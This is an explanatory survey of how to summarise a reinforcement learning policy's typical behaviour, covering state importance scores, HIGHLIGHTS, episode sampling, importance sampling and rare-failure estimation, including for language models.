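# Characterising a reinforcement learning policy's typical behaviour across large state spaces

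## What it means to describe a policy when its states cannot be listed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. The agent might play a video game or control a robot. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the action to take, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet. Anyone choosing between two agents, or deciding how closely to supervise one, needs to know how the policy behaves in practice. For a tiny task, a complete list of situations and actions is enough. Most tasks of interest have too many situations for anyone to write or read such a list, so people use a policy summary, which is a small set of examples, a graph or a text meant to convey the policy's overall behaviour.

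### The basic concepts, in a game with twenty states

In one example game, the player starts on square 1 of a ten-square path and on each turn either steps forward or waits. After square 3 the path splits into an upper and a lower lane, each one square long, which rejoin at square 5. Before every turn, a coin toss decides whether a ghost stands in the doorway between squares 7 and 8. The player loses 1 point each turn. The game ends when the player either reaches square 10 and gains 20 points or walks into the ghost and loses 20.

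A state is the situation at one time step. Here it consists of the player's square and whether the ghost is in the doorway. There are ten squares before the finish, counting the two lanes separately, so the game has 20 states in which the player must act. The actions are stepping forward and waiting, with a choice of lane at the fork. The reward is the number of points gained or lost on a turn. Together with the probability of each next state given the present state and action, these form a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects the future. In many tasks the agent sees only part of the state, and researchers call the part it sees an observation.

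An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an end. A trajectory is any sequence of consecutive states and actions, whether a whole episode or a short clip. The return is the total reward from some moment onward. In long or endless tasks researchers usually discount it, multiplying each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The small game needs no discounting, so γ = 1.

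Suppose a trained agent takes the upper lane at the fork, waits on square 7 while the ghost is in the doorway, and otherwise steps forward. If it never has to wait, it finishes in nine turns with a return of 20 − 9 = 11. It has to wait in half of its episodes, for two turns on average, so waiting adds an average of one turn per episode and the expected return from the start is 10. This is the state value of square 1. A state's value is the expected return from that state when the agent follows its policy.

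The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. On square 7 with the ghost present, stepping forward has a Q-value of −21 because the agent loses one point for the turn and 20 for the ghost. Waiting has a Q-value of 15 because the agent can expect to wait two turns and take three steps before it collects its 20 points. These figures are exact because the game is small. In a larger task, the agent has only estimates, which can be wrong.

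Visitation frequency is how often the policy, when run, reaches a given state. If η(s) is the average number of turns per episode that the agent spends in state s, the frequency is η(s) divided by the sum of η over all states. It depends on where episodes start as well as on the policy. Here are the figures for the example agent:

| Kind of state | Share of turns | Q-value of stepping forward | Q-value of waiting | Gap |
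|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open path | 70% | 10 to 19, rising towards the finish | 1 less | 1 |
| Fork at square 3 | 10% | 12 by either lane | 11 | 1 |
| Square 7, doorway clear | 10% | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Square 7, ghost in doorway | 10% | −21 | 15 | 36 |

The lower lane has a visitation frequency of zero. The policy still specifies an action for it, but episodes recorded from square 1 would never show which one.

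### Why a complete list is out of reach

Twenty states can be listed on an index card, but an agent that plays from the screen can have far too many possible inputs to list. Suppose it receives each frame as an 84 × 84 greyscale image with 256 levels per pixel. Each image has 7,056 pixels, so there are 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible inputs, or roughly 10¹⁶⁹⁹². An agent that played at 60 frames a second for a year without a break would see fewer than two billion of them.

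Most of those images are noise that no game would display, so the figure overstates the problem. Even so, a maze with 200 pellets, each eaten or uneaten, has 2²⁰⁰ arrangements of pellets, or about 10⁶⁰, not counting the positions of the player and the ghosts. Not all of these can arise in play, but the ones that can are still far too many to go through.

Large or continuous state spaces also change the form of the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that policies and Q-values cannot be stored exactly in such spaces, so most methods approximate them, usually with a neural network. This leaves no table of states and actions to read. Anyone who has the network can feed in a single state and see which action comes out, but it is hard to know which states to try.

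When a policy has too many states to list, users can't be expected to know which ones to ask about. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions and the readings of many sensors. Even a very experienced driver has probably never thought about what the car should do when a tyre explodes on the vehicle ahead. A tool that answers questions about the policy is of limited use to someone who would never think to ask about that situation.

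### Three meanings of "typical"

"What does the agent typically do?" can mean at least three different questions, and each has a different answer in the ghost game.

Typical behaviour can mean what the agent does most of the time. For the example agent, that is stepping forward, which it does on nine turns out of ten. This is the natural meaning for anyone who wants to predict an ordinary stretch of play, and it is roughly what a person learns from watching randomly chosen clips.

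Typical behaviour can also mean what the agent does in each kind of situation, with rare kinds counting as much as common ones. For example, the agent walks along the open path, takes the upper lane at the fork, goes through the doorway when it is clear and waits when it isn't. The description now includes the habit at the fork, even though the choice of lane has no effect on the score.

Describing a policy can also mean reporting what the agent does in states where the choice of action matters. The gap between the best and worst Q-values is 36 points when the ghost is in the doorway and at most 2 anywhere else, so it is enough to report that the agent waits for the ghost to leave.

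All of these descriptions are true of the same policy, but each would mislead a reader who took it for the whole. A careless agent that never waits has the same policy as the careful agent in 19 of the 20 states. It always steps forward, and the careful agent nearly always does, so a description by frequency barely separates them. Yet the ghost catches the careless agent in half its games, and its average return is −8, compared with 10 for the careful agent. Conversely, a viewer who saw only clips of the careful agent in front of the ghost might conclude that it spends its games standing still, when it steps forward on nine turns in ten. Amir and Amir (2018) raise this worry in *HIGHLIGHTS* about their own summaries, which they build from high-stakes moments. People may give particular events too much or too little weight unless the summary also conveys how likely those events are.

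Describing behaviour by kind of situation requires someone to choose the kinds, and a poor choice can make a consistent policy look erratic. The careful agent in the game follows a fixed rule, but grouping the states by square alone makes it appear to act at random on square 7, waiting on half its turns and stepping forward on the other half. This grouping leaves out the one feature the rule depends on. In a real task, some regrouping is unavoidable because the agent's own representation may be a mass of sensor readings that no viewer could follow.

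The three readings correspond closely to three criteria that Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, set out for choosing which states to show: the likelihood of encountering a state, coverage of the state space, and the importance of the decision. Their running example is a search-and-rescue robot. Selecting by importance alone might fill the summary with scenes in which the robot avoids being trapped by a collapse. Selecting for coverage would add scenes with fires, poor visibility and victims scattered over several places. They expect the best criterion to depend on what the user is trying to do. That seems correct, since an operator looking for a robot's blind spots needs different scenes from a buyer comparing two robots.

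### Explaining one decision and describing the whole policy

Most explanation methods in machine learning were built for a narrower task than describing a whole policy. A local explanation accounts for a single output, and a global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. In the ghost game, a local explanation might be that the agent waited on its seventh turn because the ghost was in the doorway and walking into it would have cost 20 points. That is correct and useful, but someone who hears it still doesn't know what the agent does at the fork. Amir and colleagues give a medical example in their 2019 article. A local explanation describes why an agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, while a global summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each.

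A local explanation usually comes after the agent has made a decision. A summary should let people anticipate the agent's behaviour before it acts, which they need to do when deciding whether to deploy it.

Global explanation methods exist for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. One method picks a set of inputs that covers different regions of the data and shows how the classifier labels each. Amir and colleagues argue that this approach does not work for agents, because an agent's action affects what it encounters next, while a classifier's answer has no effect on its next input. Waiting in front of the ghost makes sense only in light of the steps that follow, and a method that includes neither rewards nor transitions between states cannot represent that connection.

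Another, more popular route to a global view is to write the policy in a form that people can read, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews over 250 papers and counts 88 works on readable policies and 29 on policy summaries, 13 of which present sequences of states and actions. Of the 88, 54 train a policy that is readable from the outset, which does not help someone who already has an opaque agent. The other 34 fit a readable substitute to an existing policy. Milani and colleagues note that when a substitute learns by imitation, the explanation describes the approximation and not the original policy, and that the substitute may go wrong in new states because it learned from those that came up in example runs. Recorded examples avoid the first problem, since they show only actions the agent really took, but they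 share the second, because a person who watches five clips must still guess what the agent does elsewhere.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes global explanation of policies as a less mature area. Going by Saulières's counts, this is more true of summaries than of readable policies.

### The summarisation task

Two papers at the same 2018 conference on autonomous agents gave the problem its name, strategy summarisation, and its first formal statement. Amir and colleagues posed it as a challenge to the field and split it into three parts: extracting states worth showing, representing them in terms people understand, and designing an interface for exploring them. Amir and Amir formalised the problem and introduced a first algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out moments where the agent's Q-values differ widely.

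Their formulation starts from recorded runs of the agent. From these, choose a set of k trajectories

T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩

in which every trajectory consists of l consecutive states with the actions taken in them:

t = ⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩

The number k is the summary budget, which represents the time and attention a person can spare. Without this limit, one could show everything and there would be no problem to solve. Amir and Amir argue against showing everything because much of what an agent does is dull (a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour), and viewers who lose patience or attention can miss the important states. The length l provides context, since a single state-action pair, like one second of driving footage, often means little on its own. Their experiments used k = 5 and l = 40, giving 200 state-action pairs per summary.

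The 2019 article has a variant that selects single state-action pairs from a simulator. It also allows for finding the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering the state space, instead of fixing k. If the guarantee for the ghost game is one example from each row of the table above, the smallest summary has four pairs.

The fixed-budget definition does not include a measure of which T is best. With 50,000 recorded steps, there are about 2.6 × 10²¹ ways to choose five starting points for clips, and the formula does not rank them. Ranking them requires deciding what "typical" means. In the ghost game with k = 1 and l = 3, a clip chosen to reflect frequency will most likely show three steps forward, while a clip chosen for stakes will show the agent reach the doorway, wait, and go through once the ghost has gone. The fork and the ghost are too far apart to fit in one three-turn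 clip, so a user who wants to see both needs a second clip.

In practice, the analyst first records runs of the policy, and the choice of starting states limits which situations can appear in them. The analyst then selects examples by frequency, diversity or value estimates. If the recordings lack the situations of interest, a generative model can synthesise states in which to try the policy. When there are still too many examples to review individually, the analyst condenses them into a text or a graph of abstract states (groups of states treated as one). The summary then needs testing, for instance by asking people who have seen only the summary to predict what the agent will do in a state it left out.

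## Recording the runs: how many, and from which starting states

Picking clips, grouping states and writing a description all rely on the recorded runs, so they can't show behaviour that the runs never reached, such as how the agent behaves in the lower lane of the ghost game. Before recording, the analyst therefore has to decide how the agent will choose its actions, where episodes will start, whether conditions will match training or deployment, and how many episodes to run.

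As well as video, the analyst should save the state, the action, the reward, and the agent's Q-values or action probabilities at each step, plus the random seed of each episode. Later methods require the per-step data, and the seed often lets the analyst return to an interesting moment and continue from there.

### How the agent acts, and where it starts

When a policy gives action probabilities, the analyst can run it by sampling from them or by always taking the most probable action (acting greedily). This choice can greatly change the behaviour recorded. Suppose an agent in the ghost game waits with probability 90% when the ghost is in the doorway and steps forward with probability 10%. It looks exactly like the careful agent when run greedily, but when its actions are sampled, the ghost catches it in one game out of eleven.

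In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared sampled and greedy actions on ProcGen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. In the game miner, trained agents averaged 5.93 points on unseen levels when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they acted greedily. Random actions earned 1.17. In fruitbot, greedy agents did better than sampling ones, with 25.79 points against 22.89, so no correction factor converts one kind of recording into the other. One plausible explanation for miner is that a greedy agent keeps repeating a failing sequence, while a sampling agent can escape it by trying something else, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. Of eleven earlier ProcGen codebases that test agents on unseen levels, nine do not explicitly set the rule for choosing actions where they run the test.

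It is better to record the agent acting as it will in use than to rely on training logs, since agents often take extra random actions during training to explore. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), where a physical cart balances a pole, the pole regularly fell during 20-second training runs with one random action in twenty, even under policies that kept it up for several minutes without the random actions. A similar problem arises when robots sample movements in training and execute the average movement afterwards. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the two are not equivalent in general and recommends evaluating deployment behaviour directly.

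Starting states need the same care. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along every line segment on a board. In training, the agent had always started from the same position. When they started it there with a single segment already filled in, its reward fell by an order of magnitude, although it was slightly closer to finishing the level. Recording more episodes from the usual start would not have revealed this.

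Runs meant to show how an agent will behave in use should therefore start from states drawn from deployment conditions. A second set recorded under training conditions is useful for comparison. In ProcGen's heist game, longer training raised the scores of Keshari's agents to 6.94 on the levels they had trained on, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not improve their results on unseen levels. Recording only the training levels would have overstated how well the agents play unseen ones.

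### How many episodes

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The probability that n episodes all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A behaviour present in 1% of episodes is absent from 50 random episodes with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 300 episodes the figure drops to about 5%. To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the analyst needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

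which for δ = 0.05 is roughly 3/p.

| Share of episodes with the behaviour | Chance that 50 episodes miss it | Chance that 300 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97% | 29,956 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on a behaviour that has not appeared. If n episodes contain no instance of it, then with 95% confidence

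p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 50 episodes without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 5.8%. After 300 the bound is 1.0%.

These figures overstate how much a recording captures, for two reasons. First, they assume independent episodes. A greedy agent in a deterministic game with one starting state will produce the same episode every time, so 300 episodes give no more information than one. Second, they apply to a single behaviour. If an agent has twenty unrelated habits that each appear in 1% of episodes, 300 episodes will miss one of them on average.

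Measuring a rate takes many more runs than seeing the behaviour once. The simulated four-legged robot in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) failed in about 3.6 runs out of 10,000, or about once every 2,800 runs. Estimating that rate to within roughly 10% either way would take about a hundred failures, which means about 280,000 runs.

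Even a large random sample of episodes can miss a rare failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and failed about once in 110,000. A test of 50,000 random episodes would have had a 63% chance of finding no failures.

A few hundred episodes from realistic starting states seem a reasonable default for describing ordinary behaviour when simulation takes little compute. Further episodes from the same states mostly repeat behaviour already recorded, so it makes more sense to vary the starting states.

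### Steering the agent into unfamiliar states

The obvious way to widen a recording is to place the agent in random states. The trouble is that many of them may be impossible, such as a robot halfway through a wall, and it is often hard to write a rule that excludes the impossible ones. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, get around this by having a second policy drive the agent somewhere new using only legal actions:

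1. Run the agent as usual and pause at a randomly chosen state.
2. Hand control to an exploratory policy for a fixed number of steps. Its job is to reach states the agent rarely visits, ideally covering all reachable states evenly.
3. Give control back to the agent and record what it does until the episode ends.
4. Show people clips that begin at the handover.

In the ghost game, the exploratory policy could take the lower lane at the fork, and the recording would then show what the agent does there.

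Frost and colleagues tested this in a small grid world of four connected rooms. They trained an agent that did well from its starting room, then asked online workers about its behaviour in another room, where it usually failed. Each worker first watched ten clips. There were three groups of ten workers. One saw randomly chosen ordinary runs, another saw runs containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action, and the last saw runs that began after an exploratory detour. The workers then tried to pick the agent's real behaviour out of three candidate videos, where guessing would score 33%. The detour group scored 36%, the random-run group 4% and the high-certainty group 15%.

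So the detours barely lifted people above chance, but they did remove a false impression. The ordinary clips showed a competent agent, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many workers assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed from a given state, the groups scored 69%, 63% and 64%, with no significant difference. The test was also easy for the method, because the rooms were simple enough for the researchers to hand-code an exploratory policy that could reach any square. In a larger environment, they would have to train one.

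Witty and colleagues list three easier ways to do the detour: let the agent run and then force k random actions, start it from a state that a human player reached, or start it midway through another agent's run. With random actions, the analyst has to check that the episode doesn't end before the agent regains control. With the other two, the agent may visit some of the starting states anyway.

These detours cannot reach states that the original environment rules out, such as the altered Amidar board. To produce that board, Witty and colleagues needed a purpose-built version of the game whose contents they could edit. Generative models can also produce such states, as a later section explains. Detours also help little if the physics changes everywhere at deployment, because even runs that start from familiar states will then look different.

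### Evolving the starting states

Random detours may still produce ten clips that show much the same behaviour. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) searches for starting states that make the agent behave in as many different ways as possible. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, varies them, and discards the worst.

Each candidate is a starting state written as a string of bits that encodes, for example, the agent's row and column. The algorithm draws ten at random, runs the policy from each, and scores the resulting trajectories. It then creates new candidates by splicing together the bit strings of high-scoring ones (with probability 0.75) and by flipping single bits (with probability 0.5), runs the policy from these, and keeps the ten best candidates from the old and new sets combined. After 40 rounds, the trajectories from the final ten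 candidates are the demonstrations.

The score of a trajectory τ, given the set T of other trajectories, has three ingredients:

- Local diversity, D_l(τ), is the number of distinct states in τ divided by the number of states in the grid. A wandering path scores higher than a direct one.
- Global diversity, D_g(τ, T), is the distance from τ to the most similar trajectory in T, divided by the largest possible distance between two states. The distance between two trajectories is the average gap between each state on one and the nearest state on the other.
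- Certainty, C(τ), is the average probability the policy gave to the actions it took.

They combine as

F(τ, T) = D_g(τ, T) + min over t in T of √[(D_l(τ) − D_l(t))² + (C(τ) − C(t))²]

A copy of a trajectory already in the set scores zero on both terms. The formula gives a higher score to a trajectory whose certainty differs from the others', whether lower or higher, although Altmann and colleagues say they want trajectories with low certainty because those are where the agent may fail. The score does not include reward from the task.

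On an 11 × 11 grid, an agent whose training was stopped early reliably reached its target from the usual start, with a return of 34. Random starts also gave mostly high returns. The evolved starts gave a more even spread of returns, and from some of them the agent never reached the target. On a second grid, with holes that end the episode, the evolved starts had only a slight advantage over random ones.

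The grid results are weaker evidence for the search than they look. The search was compared only with the ten random starts it began from, but 40 rounds at these settings take roughly 500 more runs. The first grid has only 81 possible starting squares, so an analyst could run the agent from all of them and then pick a varied ten.

A simulated robot arm makes a better case, because its start consists of six continuous numbers, the positions of the gripper and the target, and nobody could try every combination. Altmann and colleagues compared versions of the agent trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps, using a population of 30 and 1,000 rounds. Under training conditions, the longest-trained version looked best, with an average return of about −1.6 against −1.8 for the shortest-trained. Random starts showed no informative difference in returns. From the evolved starts, returns became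 more variable with further training and the median fell, which they read as a sign of overfitting to the training conditions. A buyer choosing between the three versions would want to know this. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference by watching the trajectories.

### Keeping ordinary and widened runs apart

Widened runs don't show how often the agent normally does something. If an analyst adds 100 episodes that start in the lower lane to 100 ordinary episodes of the ghost game, the lower lane will appear in half the recorded episodes, even though the agent never normally goes there. The two kinds of run therefore belong in separate files. Claims about how often the agent does something should rest on the ordinary runs. The widened runs can support conditional claims such as "if it ends up here, it does this". In a recording with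 detours, the analyst also has to mark the handover and leave out the steps before it, because a different policy chose some of them.

There is one way to get frequencies back from a skewed recording. If the analyst knows the probability P(s) of meeting scenario s in ordinary use and the probability q(s) with which the recording selects it, each run can carry the weight w = P(s)/q(s). The estimated failure rate from N runs is then

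(1/N) × (sum of the weights of the runs that failed)

Importance sampling records rare conditions more often than they normally occur, then weights the runs to correct for this. Suppose a walking robot meets ice in 1% of runs, falls in a tenth of those, and never falls otherwise, so its true fall rate is 0.1%. A hundred ordinary runs would probably contain no falls. If half of the hundred runs take place on ice, about five will end in a fall. Each icy run has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated fall rate is 5 × 0.02/100 = 0.1%.

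The estimate is correct on average only if every scenario that can occur in use has some chance of being selected for recording. The selection probabilities must also be known, and an evolutionary search does not supply them. Uneven weights reduce the effective number of episodes. In a trial with a real robot arm, He and colleagues ran 50 weighted episodes and calculated that they were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. They estimated the original policy's failure rate at 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%.

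### Rates of behaviours too rare to sample

Importance sampling for rare failures requires a guess about which starting states lead to failure. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on weaker versions of the agent from earlier in training, which fail more often and so provide examples to learn from. Starting the finished agent from states with a high predicted risk of failure cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure by factors of 198 and 3,100 in the two tasks they tried.

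Long episodes are harder because, when the analyst skews the conditions at every step, an episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights, so small discrepancies compound. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) learn a skew that depends on the current state. They report more accurate estimates of the failure rate than plain sampling or earlier importance sampling on four sequential systems.

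Much of the newest work concerns language models, which are policies in the sense used here, with the text so far as the state and the next word fragment as the action. The rare events come from the model's own random choices, so there may be no unusual starting state to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a copy of the model until it produces the event often, samples from the copy, and weights each output by how much less likely the original was to produce it. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates are still rough, though. With 128 samples from a small model, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged a factor of about 16.

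*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model still fails after safety training has made the failure rare. The method uses the changes that this training made to the model's word probabilities to make the failure common again, measures how often it then occurs, and extrapolates back to the safety-trained model. About 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates near one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly.

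Extrapolation can also predict behaviour in a large deployment from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt triggers a behaviour, fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. A trend fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test, and the method assumes that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts.

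## Using value estimates to find the decisions that matter

A few hundred recorded episodes can contain tens of thousands of steps, and the agent's choice of action makes little difference at most of them. If the analyst saved the agent's Q-values at each step, they can find the steps where the choice matters with one subtraction per step.

### State importance

The usual score for a state s is the gap between its best and worst actions:

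I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are taken over the actions available in s. A score near zero means that all of these actions are about equally good, as long as the agent returns to its policy afterwards. The 36-point gap in front of the ghost is an example of a high score.

The score comes from research on agents that teach other agents. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, credit it to a 1996 thesis by Clouse, who used it to approximate how confident a learner was in a state. In their own work, a trained agent watches a beginner and can suggest an action only a limited number of times. They calculate I(s) from the teacher's final Q-values, so it measures how much is at stake in a state, and the teacher gives advice only when the score passes a threshold.

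In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Students generally learned a little faster when the teacher saved its suggestions for important states than when it used them all at the start, although the difference was not significant in two of six teacher-student pairings. Saving suggestions for important states in which the student was also about to make a mistake helped more.

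An analyst whose viewer will watch only five clips has a similar problem, so the score suits that task too. Silva, Glatt and Costa point out in *An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* that this kind of teaching assumes the teacher is an expert. That assumption fits summaries less well, because people often want a summary when they don't yet know how good the agent is.

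### HIGHLIGHTS, step by step

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm of Amir and Amir, builds its summary while the agent plays. With the settings from their experiments, it works as follows:

1. Start a simulated game and let the agent follow its policy. Keep a rolling list of the latest 40 states and actions.
2. At each step, calculate I(s) from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add the current state. If it is full, replace the lowest-scoring state when the current one scores higher.
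4. Ten steps after adding a state, save the rolling list as its clip. The clip then has 29 states of lead-up, the important state itself and 10 states of aftermath.
5. After each addition, wait 50 states before considering another, so that the clips don't overlap.
6. Stop after 50 games. The five clips still in the summary are the result.

This takes little memory, but the waiting rule in step 5 can exclude high-scoring states. Suppose a state with a score of 60 enters the summary and a state with a score of 300 follows twenty steps later. The algorithm skips the second state and may later drop the first because its score is low. An analyst who has saved all the Q-values can avoid this by choosing states after the recordings are finished. The analyst picks the highest-scoring state, rules out all others within 50 steps of it, and repeats the process with the remaining states until there are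 five.

Anyone implementing the published pseudocode should also empty the rolling list between games. Otherwise, if Pac-Man dies within ten steps of an important state, the clip continues into the start of the next game.

### The first experiment

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Forty online workers watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Every worker compared all three pairs of agents under three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips from the agent's play, and the first clips from its play, as if the viewer had watched from the start until time ran out.

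People chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS. Their odds of choosing correctly (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 12.09 times as high as with first-seen clips and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people were right half the time with random clips, for example, they would be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

The advantage over first-seen clips was significant for all three pairs. First-seen clips were especially misleading for the easiest pair, the 200-episode and 2,000-episode agents, possibly because the better agent took more risks early in the game. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the medium-difficulty pair, the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents, when each pair was tested separately. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were too alike for any summary to separate them, and that the weakest and strongest were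 so different that random clips were enough. They ran a follow-up with 48 people, mainly to test a more varied version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the original algorithm beat random clips on all three pairs.

On the medium pair, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir think confidence didn't rise because viewers don't know what a short summary has left out, so they can't tell whether they have seen enough.

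The experiment also didn't test whether people could describe how either agent usually plays. To choose the better agent, they may only have needed to notice that it ate ghosts while the other was eaten by them. There is little reason to expect that people could learn an agent's usual behaviour from five high-stakes clips.

### Other ways to score a state

The gap between best and worst ignores every action in between. Here are three states, each with three actions, under four different scores:

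| Q-values | Best − worst | Best − second-best | Best − average | Entropy of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.09 |
| 10, 2, −50 | 60 | 8 | 22.7 | 0.003 |
| 10, 9.9, −50 | 60 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.69 |

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Low entropy means the agent strongly prefers a few actions, so a low score marks a state as important. The values in the column are for an agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q.

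The first state is unimportant on all four scores, but the scores differ for the last two. In the second state only one action is good, while in the third state the agent can take either of two actions but must avoid the remaining one. Best minus worst is 60 for both states, whereas best minus second-best is 8 for the second state and 0.1 for the third.

Which score is better depends on the states you want to find. Best minus second-best finds states where the agent has to get one particular action right, while best minus worst finds states where a bad choice would greatly reduce the expected return. Suppose a car can avoid a crash by braking or by swerving, and its four actions have Q-values of 10, 10, −50 and −50. Best minus worst is 60, but best minus second-best is zero, although half the actions lead to a crash.

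Best minus average falls in between. For an agent that normally takes its best action, it is the expected loss from taking one random action instead. Amir and Amir suggest variance as another possible refinement, but in this example it ranks the third state above the second, because two of the three values are far from the outlier instead of one. Milani and colleagues describe a variant from VIPER, a method that fits decision trees to policies. This variant subtracts the lowest Q-value from the state's value V(s), which is the same as best minus worst if the agent always takes its highest-valued action.

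Scores also differ in scale between agents. In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, each teacher had its own range of importance values, so a threshold that works for one agent may select every state or none for another. Selecting the highest-scoring fixed percentage of states, such as the top 1%, is safer.

### Critical states

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines a critical state as one where the policy's entropy is below a threshold, or where the best action's Q-value exceeds the average across actions by more than a threshold.

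Entropy identifies critical states only if the agent had a reason to act randomly when its choice of action doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a training method that rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can without losing much return. An agent trained for return alone may become almost deterministic everywhere, which would make every state look critical.

Even with soft actor-critic, they found the Q-value gap more reliable. One reason is that an agent can learn a high-entropy policy without behaving randomly. If the simulator reduces every steering command above 1 to exactly 1, a policy can raise its entropy by spreading its probability over many commands above 1, and the car will still turn as hard as it can every time.

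Their main test used two policies for steering a simulated car through slower highway traffic. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640, but it failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. For each policy, the researchers:

1. recorded 10,000 steps;
2. kept the 10% with the largest gaps;
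3. sorted these into ten clusters, using the output of the network's last hidden layer to judge similarity;
4. showed people the most critical state from each cluster.

Sixty online workers took part. One group saw the critical states, another saw a minute of driving, and the rest saw random states. All then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly. They were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy in dangerous situations, so the critical states raised trust in both cars as well as helping participants tell them apart.

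### Scoring whole runs

A viewer may want to see one complete run instead of several moments. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score a run τ by averaging over its steps:

I(τ) = average over (s, a) in τ of [(max Q − min Q) × R(s, a)]

They tried several versions of the extra factor R, including the agent's certainty and the error in its value estimates. The best version measured closeness to the goal by dividing the value of the current state by the value of the final state.

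The runs used to test the scores came from throughout an agent's training and included both good and bad ones. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five runs that scored highest on the Q-value gap alone averaged a reward of 117 and lasted the full 1,000 steps. With the goal factor included, the top five averaged 207 and took 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the difference was tiny, at 70.0 steps against 68.8.

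They also replayed the top run from each game, forcing a different action at one step each time. Every detour gave a worse result when they had chosen the run with the goal factor, but some gave a better result when they had chosen it by the gap alone. These replays help answer the question "why this route and not another?"

However, an analyst can also find good runs by sorting the recordings by reward earned, a simple alternative to the score that the comparison left out. The best runs are also not the typical ones. Clifford F and colleagues note that their ranking offers less insight when all the runs come from a fully trained agent, because most of them are then nearly identical in quality. Someone describing a finished policy is usually in this situation.

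### Many actions, or infinitely many

Amir and Amir warn that scoring a state by its best action value minus its worst may make little sense when an agent has many actions, because it would never consider the worst one. If a state has 99 actions worth 10 points and one worth −50, it scores 60, even though the 99 are equally good. If most states contain one such bad action, most will score highly. Signs of this problem are a histogram of scores with no clear tail and "important" clips in which nothing seems to be at stake.

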